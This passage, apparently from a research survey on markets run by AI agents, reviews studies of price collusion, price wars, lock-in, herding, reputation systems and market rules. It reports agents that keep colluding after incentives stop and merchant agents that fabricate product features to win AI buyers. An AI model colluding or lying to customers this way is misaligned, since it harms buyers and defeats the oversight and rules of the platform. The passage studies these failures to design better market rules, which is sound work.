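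| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the incentive thus did little to stop two of the three models. The unexplained penalty also did little, unlike Garra's, but it was weaker. It took away 10 points for accepting work without the full record, which only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting good work. Rejecting good work also earned nothing, so an agent had no reason to prefer it. Garra's penalty, by contrast, could leave a colluding seller worse off than an honest one.

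Replacing one of the two colluding agents interrupted the collusion, but the other agent still tended to accept. When the reward stopped, the remaining agent accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the time for the three models in the table's order, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek's agents colluded in every run in both cases.

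Of the remedies that left the agents' memories intact, removing the length limit was the most reliable. It allowed the agents to follow the rule, and they then accepted faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

The rule made acceptance impossible, so these agents had some excuse for breaking it, and Cahyono regards the start of the collusion as a reasonable adaptation. Whether the collusion continued also depended on the task. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of testing code, it continued in only 1 of 25 rounds after they were told that the reward had stopped.

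Cahyono also ran two market pilots with GPT-6-Luna. The first used Fish and colleagues' market and profit wording. In three of five markets, both sellers settled on prices between $1.70 and about 20% above the monopoly price, and in the other two they charged more. Cahyono then continued the three markets in that range for ten periods each. Prices stayed in the range in all 30 periods when both sellers remained, in 9 with one new seller, and in 1 with two new sellers.

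Prices rose out of the range because the new sellers started near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price. The change therefore isn't evidence that replacing sellers ended the collusion. A firm that erased its pricing agent's memory to stop collusion could make its customers pay more, at least for a while.

The second pilot was an auction with five buyers and five sellers, in which the sellers could chat and were told to raise their margins. Prices ended clearly above the competitive level of $90 in only one of five sessions, at about $97. After that, prices didn't change whether Cahyono kept the pressure on the sellers, removed it or erased their memories. Sellers without memories read the public record of trades and copied the last price. Each could sell only one lot per hour, so none could gain by undercutting. Cahyono concludes that neither pilot gave a usable test, because new agents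 didn't price competitively.

### When firms undercut each other into bankruptcy

Karten and colleagues found the opposite problem in "The Crash", another Agent Bazaar experiment. Five firms sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads and a tax on its cash. A firm that ran out of money left the market permanently. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each bought from the cheapest firm it could see.

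If the firms share the customers equally and everyone buys one unit, each firm sells six units a day. It has to charge about $1.33 to cover its overheads, so even a price above the $1 cost can lead to bankruptcy. These were the results when each customer compared three firms:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
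| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

With Gemini and GPT-5.4, firms undercut each other until most of them failed, and the survivors then raised their prices to more than three times the cost. Each percentage is based on only 15 firms, five in each of three runs, but the difference between Gemini and Claude is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

More firms failed when customers compared more prices. In their introduction, Karten and colleagues attribute this to firms seeing more of their *rivals'* prices, but in their results they describe the setting they varied as the number of firms each *customer* compared. Customers who compare more firms are more likely to find the cheapest one. By a simple calculation, if each of the 30 customers saw only one of the five firms, chosen at random, the cheapest would serve six, the same as any other. If each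 compared three firms, 60% would see the cheapest, so it would serve 18. If each compared all five, it would serve all 30, and the other firms would sell nothing but still have to pay their overheads.

Karten and colleagues also told some firms to keep their prices above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm, giving three of the five firms this instruction kept bankruptcies to 20% or less with every model. But more than 65% of firms failed when customers compared all five, even if every firm had the instruction. This is probably because a firm with a sensible price still sells nothing if a rival's price is slightly lower.

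### Trades that never happen

Agents can also lose money by being too slow to agree. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each wanted to trade one unit per round, and each knew only its own reservation price. These prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. In theory, the price should settle at $2.00, with six trades per round.

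In Smith's experiment, people came close to this outcome by the fifth round. The agents did less well. The table shows results for the fifth round, with the agents' results averaged over ten runs. The spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |
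| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The best possible set of trades creates a surplus of $7.50 per round. The buyer who values the item at $3.25 and the seller who would take $0.75 contribute $2.50, the next pair $2.00, and so on down to the sixth pair, who both value it at $2.00 and gain nothing by trading. A market can therefore miss that last trade without losing any surplus, but GPT-5.4's markets lost about a third of the total, or $2.50.

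The agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, to keep as much profit as they could. GPT-5.4's agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best buying and selling prices had almost closed. A gap of $1 takes 100 one-cent steps to close, and a round lasted at most 300 turns, so time often ran out. Gemini's agents were more willing to accept an offer when the gap was still about 50 cents. Longer rounds might have allowed more trades, but the agents would still have needed hundreds of messages to find a price.

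GPT-5.4 mini did better than the two larger models, but the study doesn't establish why. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted offers when the gap was still about 25 cents, but this can't fully explain the result, because Gemini's agents closed even wider gaps and still did worse. The experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of model size, and three models are too few to show a pattern.

These results make collusion harder to detect. With two of the three models, average prices ended up above $2.00 even though the eleven sellers couldn't talk to each other. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* warns that researchers can't treat high prices as proof of collusion if agents fail to reach the competitive price even without colluding.

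### What favours high prices or a price war

The markets differ in how much a seller gains by undercutting. In Fish and colleagues' market, the best price cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by about 22% for one period. In The Crash, a firm that undercuts four equally priced rivals by a cent can win five times as many customers if everyone compares all the prices. Retaliation has to be much harsher to outweigh a gain that large, and when one of the five firms retaliates, it also hurts the three others that didn't undercut.

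But collusion is still possible with more sellers or identical products. Calvano and colleagues' programs reached an index of 0.56 with four sellers, and more than 0.77 with two sellers of identical products. Cahyono cites research by Keppo and co-authors in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. Memory may also matter. Fish and colleagues' agents could look back 100 periods and keep notes, while the firms in The Crash saw only their last three days. But Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to collude with only one period of memory, though it took them a very long time.

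The choice of model can matter as much as the market. All the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived conditions that bankrupted most of those run by Gemini. Karten and colleagues count this as a stable market, but customers paid $1.94 for something that cost $1 to make, well above the $1.33 that would cover overheads before the tax. A researcher looking for collusion might see that price as a warning sign.

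Price wars are difficult to prevent safely, because an instruction that saves firms from bankruptcy in one market could help them overcharge in another. Karten and colleagues told firms not to follow their rivals' prices down, and also trained a model to keep prices stable, which a later section covers. But when Fish and colleagues gave agents a plan to avoid price wars, the agents charged more.

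## How early and capable agents come to dominate

When a seller's agent wins a sale, by replying first or running on a stronger model, that sale can help it win others. The buyer may leave a rating that attracts other buyers, and the profit can pay for a better model or more computing power. Economists call it lock-in when the lead grows so large that even a better newcomer can't catch up.

### How a small lead grows

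Suppose two sellers, A and B, do equally good work and share 100 buyers a month. In the first month, A happens to get 52 buyers and B gets 48. Every buyer leaves a good rating. If each month's buyers choose in proportion to the number of good ratings each seller received the month before, A gets 52 buyers every month and its lead never grows.

Now suppose buyers favour the leader more strongly than that:

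A's sales ÷ B's sales = (A's ratings last month ÷ B's ratings last month)²

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's sales | 52 | 54 | 58 | 65 | 78 | 93 | 99 |
| B's sales | 48 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

A takes nearly the whole market, though its work is never better than B's. If each sale earns $1, A makes $56 more than B in the fifth month. If A spends that money on a stronger model, B will fall behind in quality too.

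A capacity limit stops this process early. If A can serve only 60 buyers a month, B keeps the other 40. Demand for different tasks can also keep one seller from dominating the whole market. Suppose another 100 buyers need a second task, which is rated separately, and B starts with 52 of them. Each seller ends up with 99 buyers for one task and one for the other. An overall measure of concentration would then show an evenly divided market, even though buyers of each task face a near-monopoly.

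A new agent with no ratings gets no buyers under this rule, however good it is. It can attract buyers only if they have a reason to look past the ratings, for example because the leading agent is at capacity or has raised its prices.

### Do AI buyers follow a leader?

Lock-in therefore depends on how strongly buyers' agents respond to popularity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* tested this with 13 models, using the design of Music Lab, an earlier experiment with people. Each agent picked four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

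With every model, agents that saw the counts recommended a different mix of songs from agents that chose independently. Seeing the counts also made a song's popularity vary much more between separate groups of agents that used the same model. Each effect was stronger for 12 of the 13 models when the list also put the most popular songs first. With the list in that order, all 13 models showed the same pattern: the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

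More capable models were less prone to herding. When songs were ranked by popularity, results with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than with people. Songs also never sell out or rise in price, both of which hold back a popular seller.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents chose among 20 trucking companies each day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three companies, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. On the first day, one company attracted up to 76% of the requests. The same company was the most common first choice for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even when agents saw the companies' true reliability instead of ratings. This lead came from preferences that the models shared, so a seller can dominate before feedback from ratings begins.

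Higher prices then drew agents away from the favourite. A company with room for 50 tons that received requests for 150 would raise its price by 20% the next day. Agents then tried cheaper companies that had no ratings, and within 30 days those companies' ratings came close to their true quality. When agents could see how much room each company had left, concentration fell by a third. Using a mix of models from the three vendors made no clear difference.

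In real freight, a company's reliability affects whether deliveries go wrong. Ezaki and colleagues left this out, so reliability affected only what agents saw. Trucks also have limited space, whereas a company can run many copies of a successful AI agent at once.

### A job market for agents

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, studied what happens when workers can do several jobs at once. They built a simulated freelance market, similar to Upwork or Fiverr. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Clients can't see an agent's skill, only its bid and its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. With the default settings, they rank bids by this score:

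score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4

Say an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids the full budget of $10 for a job. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid less than $4.94 to beat it. The established agent's reputation is therefore worth about half the fee, even if the newcomer would do the job equally well.

Chiu and colleagues studied concentration using agents that acted at random. Raising the number of jobs each agent could take on at once from one to eight made the market much more unequal when there were few kinds of job, but only slightly more unequal when there were many. In a separate test, adding kinds of job lowered the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one agent has everything. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to agents finding different niches. Clients within a niche may still have little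 choice, as in the example with two tasks.

The results with actual AI models were far less concentrated than the "rapid monopolization" in the abstract suggests. Eight models competed with two agents that followed fixed rules, so an equal share would have been 10%. GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, with 15.0% of all earnings, followed by GPT-5 with 14.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7%. However, each agent could take only three of the roughly 13 jobs available per round, so no agent could have won more than about 23% of the jobs.

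Chiu and colleagues also looked for the abilities that made agents successful. They prompted some agents to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. In markets of 16 agents, where all the AI agents ran on GPT-5, these agents averaged 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% and 9.3% for agents given one of two standard prompts. When they tested the three instructions separately, self-assessment helped most, raising the average share from 10.2% to 14.8%. The other two each added about three points.

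The prompt behind this advantage costs little more to run than a standard one, because it is only about 350 tokens (short pieces of text) longer. Rivals could copy it in minutes, and if everyone used it, nobody would gain a larger share. An advantage that comes from a prompt should therefore fade faster than one that comes from hundreds of good reviews.

The market's rules had a large effect on pay. When everyone could see the winning bids, agents undercut each other, and the average winning bid fell to 61% of the client's budget by the last ten rounds, compared with 71% when bids were secret. Prices fell in every variant Chiu and colleagues tried. Paying agents for the quality of their work raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, though some of this increase may be because clients paid less for poor work. Agents also trained more on average under this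 rule, but not in every variant.

Chiu and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that reputation would matter less if clients could check the work easily and reliably. A newcomer could then prove itself on its first job. They also suspect that agents would compete almost entirely on price, which could push pay down further.

### What changes as agents gain a history

In the freelance market, agents worked for simulated clients. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a system in which agents hired each other. It had 25 agents with different skills, from five model families. In each round, every agent received two tasks that it had to delegate, and it could bid for the others' tasks. After seeing the finished work, the hiring agent chose what percentage of the price to pay, from 50% to 100%, and that percentage went on both agents' records.

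Over 24 rounds, some model families came to do mostly paid work while others mostly hired others, although nobody had assigned these roles. Trade also became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient for trading volume rising from about 0.30 to 0.40.

In Liu and colleagues' market, a few agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts, but wealth was more equal than in a version where agents did all their own tasks (a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42). Agents in the market also ended up more than three times as rich on average. Wealth was probably more equal because agents could profit from hiring as well as from doing the work. An agent that hired another to do a task kept the difference between the task's reward and what it paid.

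Early positions still tended to last. About a third of the agents in the poorest quarter after round 6 had left it by round 24, whereas about three-quarters would have left if ranks had been reshuffled at random. Liu and colleagues take the one-third figure as a sign that the market wasn't rigid.

Agents also often hired those that had hired them. Among DeepSeek's agents, about 65% of trading links ran in both directions. Liu and colleagues estimate about 8% for a random network, but that looks too low. There are 600 possible links between 25 agents, or about 800 including the agents that joined later, and more than 300 were in use by the end. In a random network that dense, between a third and a half of the links would run both ways. DeepSeek's agents still exceed that, but the evidence for lasting partnerships is weaker than the 8% estimate suggests.

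DeepSeek's agents tended to end up richest and Claude Haiku 4.5's poorest, although Haiku cost about 13 times as much to run. All the agents could hire the same helper models to carry out the work, so these results reflect how well the models traded, not how well they did the tasks. DeepSeek's agents also bid the least, with a median of about $2.50, compared with $4 to $5 for Claude and GPT.

Every six rounds, Liu and colleagues removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills but no reputation. When they instead replaced three agents every three rounds, every outcome they tested got worse. This raised the number of replacements over the run from four to about 24, in a market of 25 agents.

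Faster replacement erases reputations, but it also fills the market with copies of a few agents, and this test can't separate the two effects. In a run of 48 rounds at the normal replacement rate, disputes increased as the agents became more alike, which suggests that the copies matter. Liu and colleagues ran each of these variations only once.

*Market-Bench* (2026), another simulated market, also became more unequal without producing a monopoly. The Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the top four agents' share from 23% to 33%. The agents' ranks kept changing, but about 60% of the agents were effectively inactive by the end, so a market can have high turnover at the top even when most participants have effectively dropped out.

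### Evidence from a real agent market

Markets where agents hire each other also exist outside simulations. Chiu and colleagues list several that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig, Clawlancer and WORQ. They describe sites where registering a new agent is cheap, there are few checks, and few agents have a long record. Buyers on such sites have good reason to prefer agents with a long record.

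*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) covers a small market with 22 places for agents. On October 19, 2026, the top four agents had a combined share of 97.2%. Three days later, the Gini coefficient was 0.75 for the agents' raw activity and 0.58 for a measure that reflects the system's taxes and refunds.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If four of 22 agents hold 97.2% of something, its Gini coefficient is at least 0.79. Either concentration fell over those three days, or the figures measure different things. A new version of the system went live on October 19, so its rules may also have changed.

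The market was clearly concentrated, but a few snapshots can't show why. The top agents might have started early, run on better models or benefited from the rules. The simulations can separate these causes but depend on invented customers and prices. There is no good evidence from a real market that an early lead among AI agents lasts.

### Might powerful agents trade only with each other?

So far, weaker agents have lost business but stayed in the same market as stronger ones. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which the two groups would stop trading with each other.

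In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which can be people, firms or AI systems. Each agent spends all its money every period and always divides it among suppliers in the same proportions. A dollar spent on a given supplier always brings the same benefit. Agents care only about their average benefit in the long run.

Take two agents, A and B, that start with half the money each. A dollar brings either of them a benefit of 10 if it spends the dollar on its own products, and 15 if it buys from the other. Let *p* be the share of its money that A spends on B, and *q* the share that B spends on A. In the long run A holds *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*) of the money, so:

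A's benefit = q ÷ (p + q) × [15p + 10(1 − p)]

| A buys from | B buys from | A's benefit | B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Itself | A | 10 | 0 |
| Itself | Itself | 5 | 5 |

A and B both do better by trading with each other than by not trading. But if B buys from A, A can raise its benefit from 7.5 to 10 if it stops buying from B, because A then ends up with all the money. B has the same incentive, so the trade breaks down. Spending everything on B's products halves A's share of the money, so this is worthwhile for A only if those products bring it at least twice the benefit of its own.

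Cai and colleagues consider two powerful agents and two less capable humans. They assume that a dollar spent on either powerful agent brings any buyer more than a dollar spent on either human, so the powerful agents never buy from the humans. The humans never get back the money they spend on the powerful agents, and those who keep buying from them eventually run out. In equilibrium, each group trades only within itself, so the powerful agents are of no use to the humans.

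This conflicts with comparative advantage, the standard argument for why a country or person that is worse at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose an AI agent can write 12 reports or process 12 claims in an hour, while a person can write one report or process four claims. The AI agent is better at both, but they can trade two claims for one report:

- The person processes four claims in an hour and receives two reports. Working alone, she would have written one.
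- The AI agent spends 10 minutes writing two reports and receives four processed claims, which would have taken it 20 minutes.

The person and the AI agent both gain because the person gives up less by processing claims. If a report costs $1 and a claim 50 cents, the AI agent gets more for a dollar by hiring the person than by doing the work itself. This violates the theorem's central assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed. Under that assumption, the person can't win work by lowering her price or by specialising.

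The model also assumes that buyers judge a purchase only by its effect in the distant future, which people who need medicine today can't do. It leaves out ways money can return to people without the AI agents buying anything from them, such as taxes or shares in the firms that run the agents. Cai and colleagues plan to extend the model to different kinds of products, buyers who care about the near future and a growing supply of money.

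However, comparative advantage implies only that some trade benefits both sides, not that the person can live on what she earns. And if explaining the claims to her and checking her work takes the AI agent more than the 10 minutes it saves, the agent will do the job itself. A gap in ability could therefore end trade in practice, but because of the time it takes to deal with people, not for the reason given in the theorem.

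Agents sometimes prefer to trade within their own model family. When Liu and colleagues revealed each agent's model family in Diagon, the share of trades between families fell from 86% to 67%. Most trades still crossed family lines, but the drop is evidence that agents sort themselves by family rather than by power.

### Would unequal access widen inequality?

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of unequal access: some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some can run many at once. Access to an AI model isn't enough, because a working agent also needs tools and other software that only a few providers offer. Some people choose not to use an agent, so differences in use don't always mean someone has been shut out.

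Wealthier people could buy better agents, get better deals and use the gains to buy still better agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points to early evidence, including from Anthropic's office market, that users of weaker agents lose money in negotiations. But it argues that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users, and that agents could greatly reduce it. It leaves open whether inequality between users of different agents would be worse than the existing inequality between platforms and their users.

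The answer depends partly on whom we compare. A car dealer negotiates hundreds of sales a year, while most buyers negotiate one every few years. Suppose there is a surplus of $4,000 to divide, and the dealer's own methods stay the same:

| Buyer | Buyer's gain | Dealer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiates alone | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Uses a cheap agent | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Uses the best agent | $2,000 | $2,000 |

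Before agents, every buyer gained $1,000. With agents, buyers who have the best one gain $400 more than buyers who have a cheap one, but both groups gain more than they did before. Their extra gains come from the dealer, so inequality falls between buyers and the dealer even though it rises among buyers. If the dealer then gets a better agent too, people who still negotiate alone may gain less than $1,000, so in this example having no agent is a bigger problem than having a cheap one.

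Falling model prices would help people who can't afford any agent today, but they would close the gap between cheap and expensive agents only if the best ones stopped pulling ahead or extra ability stopped bringing better deals. There are some signs that extra ability does stop helping. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, earned slightly more than GPT-5 in the simulated job market, and DeepSeek's inexpensive model did best in Diagon. But weaker models got worse prices in Anthropic's market and in the simulated car sales, where most of the outcome depended on bargaining. Even if models became cheaper, people with more money could still run more agents.

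Cheap agents should help ordinary buyers more than new sellers. A buyer with money to spend rarely needs a track record, so a capable agent gives her much of what a frequent trader has. But a new seller has no ratings, even if she uses the same model as the market leader. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, she would have to do a $10 job for less than $5.

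## Market rules that could limit exploitation

A market's operator decides when buyers see offers, what sellers must put at risk and which deals go through. Good rules can prevent some exploitation even if the agents remain impatient, dishonest or unequal, though traders can try to evade each rule.

### Collecting offers before comparing them

A platform can stop agents from taking the first offer by holding all offers until a set time, then showing them together. The idea comes from financial exchanges, where speed also causes a problem. An ordinary exchange processes orders one at a time, as they arrive. When the price of one security jumps, a closely related one is briefly mispriced, and the trader whose order arrives first takes the profit.

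*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes how traders compete on speed. Spread Networks laid a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. Traders use this speed to profit from brief price gaps between securities, which were worth about $75 million a year for one pair that tracks the same American share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, so traders had to be faster to exploit them, but the profit on each unit traded barely changed.

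Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges run frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as one second, then finds the price at which supply meets demand, and everyone trades at that price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the rest gains only from news that arrives during one particular millisecond of each second:

value of a speed advantage = lead ÷ interval = 1 ÷ 1,000 of its value in continuous trading

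If several fast traders see the same news in time to trade on it, they have to outbid each other, so the profit goes to the other side of the trade through a better price.

The same timing would help the customer in the earlier example, whose suitable offers of $12, $10 and $8 arrive in that order. If the platform waits ten seconds and then shows all three, her agent can take the $8 offer instead of the $12 one. The window opens when she sends her request, so a seller that replies after nine seconds competes equally with one that replies after one second, and would gain nothing from a faster system. Unlike shares, meals and repairs differ in quality, so the agent would still have to choose among the offers, and the customer would pay the price the chosen seller offered.

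Offers should stay hidden until the window closes. If offers were visible, a trader on an exchange could post a large order early to mislead others, then withdraw it at the last moment. Visible offers can also influence the prices AI agents choose. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the first visible offer shifted later ones towards it. A seller that planned to ask $8 might ask $11 after seeing a rival ask $12.

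### What the wait costs

On an exchange, traders arrive at random moments and wait half the interval on average. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) calculates the total loss as the average cost of waiting, times half the interval, times the number of traders. But a shopper whose request opens the window waits for the full interval. Suppose each minute costs her 10 cents. If the three offers arrive in random order, comparing them all saves her $2 on average, so any window shorter than 20 minutes is worth the wait. A ten-second window would cost her less than two cents. But a window long enough for human sellers to reply might last a day, which is too long for someone ordering dinner.

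In Aldridge's model, batch auctions produce less welfare than continuous trading because urgent traders can't trade at once and some orders go unfilled. This ranking doesn't directly apply to shopping agents. The model treats a price as a transfer between traders, so a cheaper meal for the customer doesn't count as a gain, and its traders never accept an offer carelessly. Delay can still hurt urgent shoppers, so a platform could let customers shorten the batch window. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) also reports that batch auctions don't always beat continuous trading when some investors have private information.

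Exchanges have adopted the idea only in part. Major exchanges haven't replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Cboe Europe and Deutsche Börse run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and that the American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. No one seems to have tested a fixed window in a market of AI agents.

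Sellers could get around a waiting period for purchases. One could make an offer that expires after three seconds, or promise the agent a discount for paying at once, so the platform would have to keep offers valid until the period ends and block earlier payments. A seller with ten accounts could also submit ten offers. In Microsoft's simulation, longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases, and agents in other tests favoured certain positions on a page, so the platform would need to limit the number of offers per seller and shuffle their order.

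### How large a penalty has to be

Waiting for the $8 offer doesn't help if the seller is lying about what it includes. Suppose a lie earns a seller *g* dollars more than an honest sale would, the platform catches it with probability *p*, and being caught costs the seller *F* dollars. On average the lie earns:

g − p × F

The seller loses money on average by lying only if *p* × *F* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from lying. If the gain is $10 and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.2, or $50. With a $45 penalty, the seller would still gain $1 on average. If the platform doubled the chance of detection to 40%, any penalty above $25 would be enough, so better inspection can replace heavier punishment.

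The $50 covers everything the seller loses when caught, so if a refund to the buyer already takes back the $10 gain, a further penalty of just over $40 is enough.

A deposit ensures that the seller can pay. In TruthMarketTwin, an escrow that worked this way cut deceptive sales from 13% to 3%. But the deposit has to grow with the number of unfinished sales. Otherwise, a seller could deposit $60 once, gain $1,000 by lying to 100 buyers before the first complaint arrives, and lose only the deposit.

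Honest sellers bear some of the cost of deposits. With a $60 deposit on every sale, a seller with 100 orders in progress has $6,000 tied up, which is harder for a newcomer than for an established firm. If the platform wrongly keeps the deposit on 5% of honest sales, the seller loses an average of $3 per honest sale.

### Why ratings can't stop false identities on their own

A bad rating also works as a penalty, because it reduces the seller's future sales. The prospect of losing $60 of later profit deters a seller as much as a $60 deposit would. But if the seller can open another account for $2, and buyers trust it about as much as the old one, being caught costs only $2. Lying to gain $10 is then profitable even if the platform detects every lie.

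The deceiver that Karten and colleagues simulated was in an even better position, because each account it opened started with a better reputation than the one it had just dropped.

A platform could give new accounts a much lower starting reputation, but this would penalise honest newcomers for deceptive sellers' behaviour, and newcomers already have to work for far less than established sellers. A deposit avoids this problem because a seller who lies loses the money even after switching to a new name. However, someone must first establish that the seller lied, which is often difficult.

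### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tests a penalty that a platform could use when it can't check sellers' claims and sees only buyers' complaints. Its simulated market used the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each AI merchant saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to compete with similar products. If the merchant added a feature the product didn't have, the study counted it as a fabrication.

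Instructing every merchant to be honest did little to prevent lying. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added to listings were false, depending on the model. Of the six wordings tried, only a warning about the penalty helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 48% and 43% of the added features were still false. The lies also worked on AI buyers, who chose a listing with false features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

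The penalty lowers a merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, by:

c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

The platform sets the overall severity of the penalty by choosing *c*. Merchants with a complaint rate below 7.5% lose nothing, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Above that rate, trusted merchants lose more. Buyers check their claims less carefully, so each lie is less likely to cause a complaint, and the deterrence condition therefore requires a larger penalty. For example, if *c* is 1 and 17.5% of buyers complain, a perfect reputation drops by 0.46, while a reputation of 0.5 drops by 0.28. Reputation recovers gradually in later rounds.

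Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 96% under three standard reputation systems, 91% under a fixed penalty with no allowance for mistakes, and 89% under the same rule without its allowance for mistakes. Counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales, the full rule did best with all four models in the study.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by taking sales away from merchants that lied. On its own, it barely changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when software responded to a drop in reputation by adding a note to reconsider what they had changed. When the merchants kept that note in memory, the share of their additions that was false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note added at the same moments had almost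 no effect.

A platform usually can't add notes to another company's merchant agent. The agent's owner would have to add them, and has some reason to, since lost reputation means lost sales. But an owner could also use the warning to lie more carefully. When the researchers told merchants to exploit the 7.5% allowance, the merchants exceeded it and lost their reputations, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated perfectly could stay just inside the allowance, but would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if satisfied buyers complained by mistake four times as often.

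The study leaves colluding merchants and reputation across several platforms for later work. The rule also doesn't stop a merchant from escaping a penalty by abandoning the penalized account and returning under a false identity. A competitor could also use false complaints to get an honest merchant penalized. If 5 of the merchant's 100 buyers complain by mistake, three false complaints from the competitor's accounts are enough to push the merchant over the limit.

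### Eight sets of rules against traders who don't deliver

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several remedies in one market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit produced and gaining 3 points per unit consumed of the other two, which it had to get by barter. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

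The agents traded for 200 rounds and could always send messages. After every 50 rounds Ng and Shen added programs that cheated in every trade, until there were 16 of them. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned:

| Rule | How it worked | First 50 rounds, no cheats | Last 50 rounds, 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out both sides of a trade at once | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
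| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No further rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A signed promise, with 6 points payable for breaking it | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
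| Court | A victim pays 1 point to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private fines | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation's advantage over messages alone grew from 13% in the first 50 rounds to 44% in the last 50. The mediator was free to use, and honest agents gave up nothing by using it. Four of the rules did worse than messages alone even before any cheats arrived, so the rules' costs or complications seem to have hurt the market.

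Contracts reduced trade the most. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 using messages alone, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. By the deterrence condition, an agent should never have gained from breaking a promise to deliver one unit, because detection was certain and the 6-point penalty was twice the unit's value. The breaches may have involved larger contracts, where the same penalty was too small, or agents that had promised goods they didn't have.

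The reputation system favoured cheats because newcomers began with a perfect score of 1 and each trade changed only a tenth of it. A program that cheated five times in a row still had a score of 0.59. This flaw can't explain why reputation also did worse than messages alone in the first 50 rounds.

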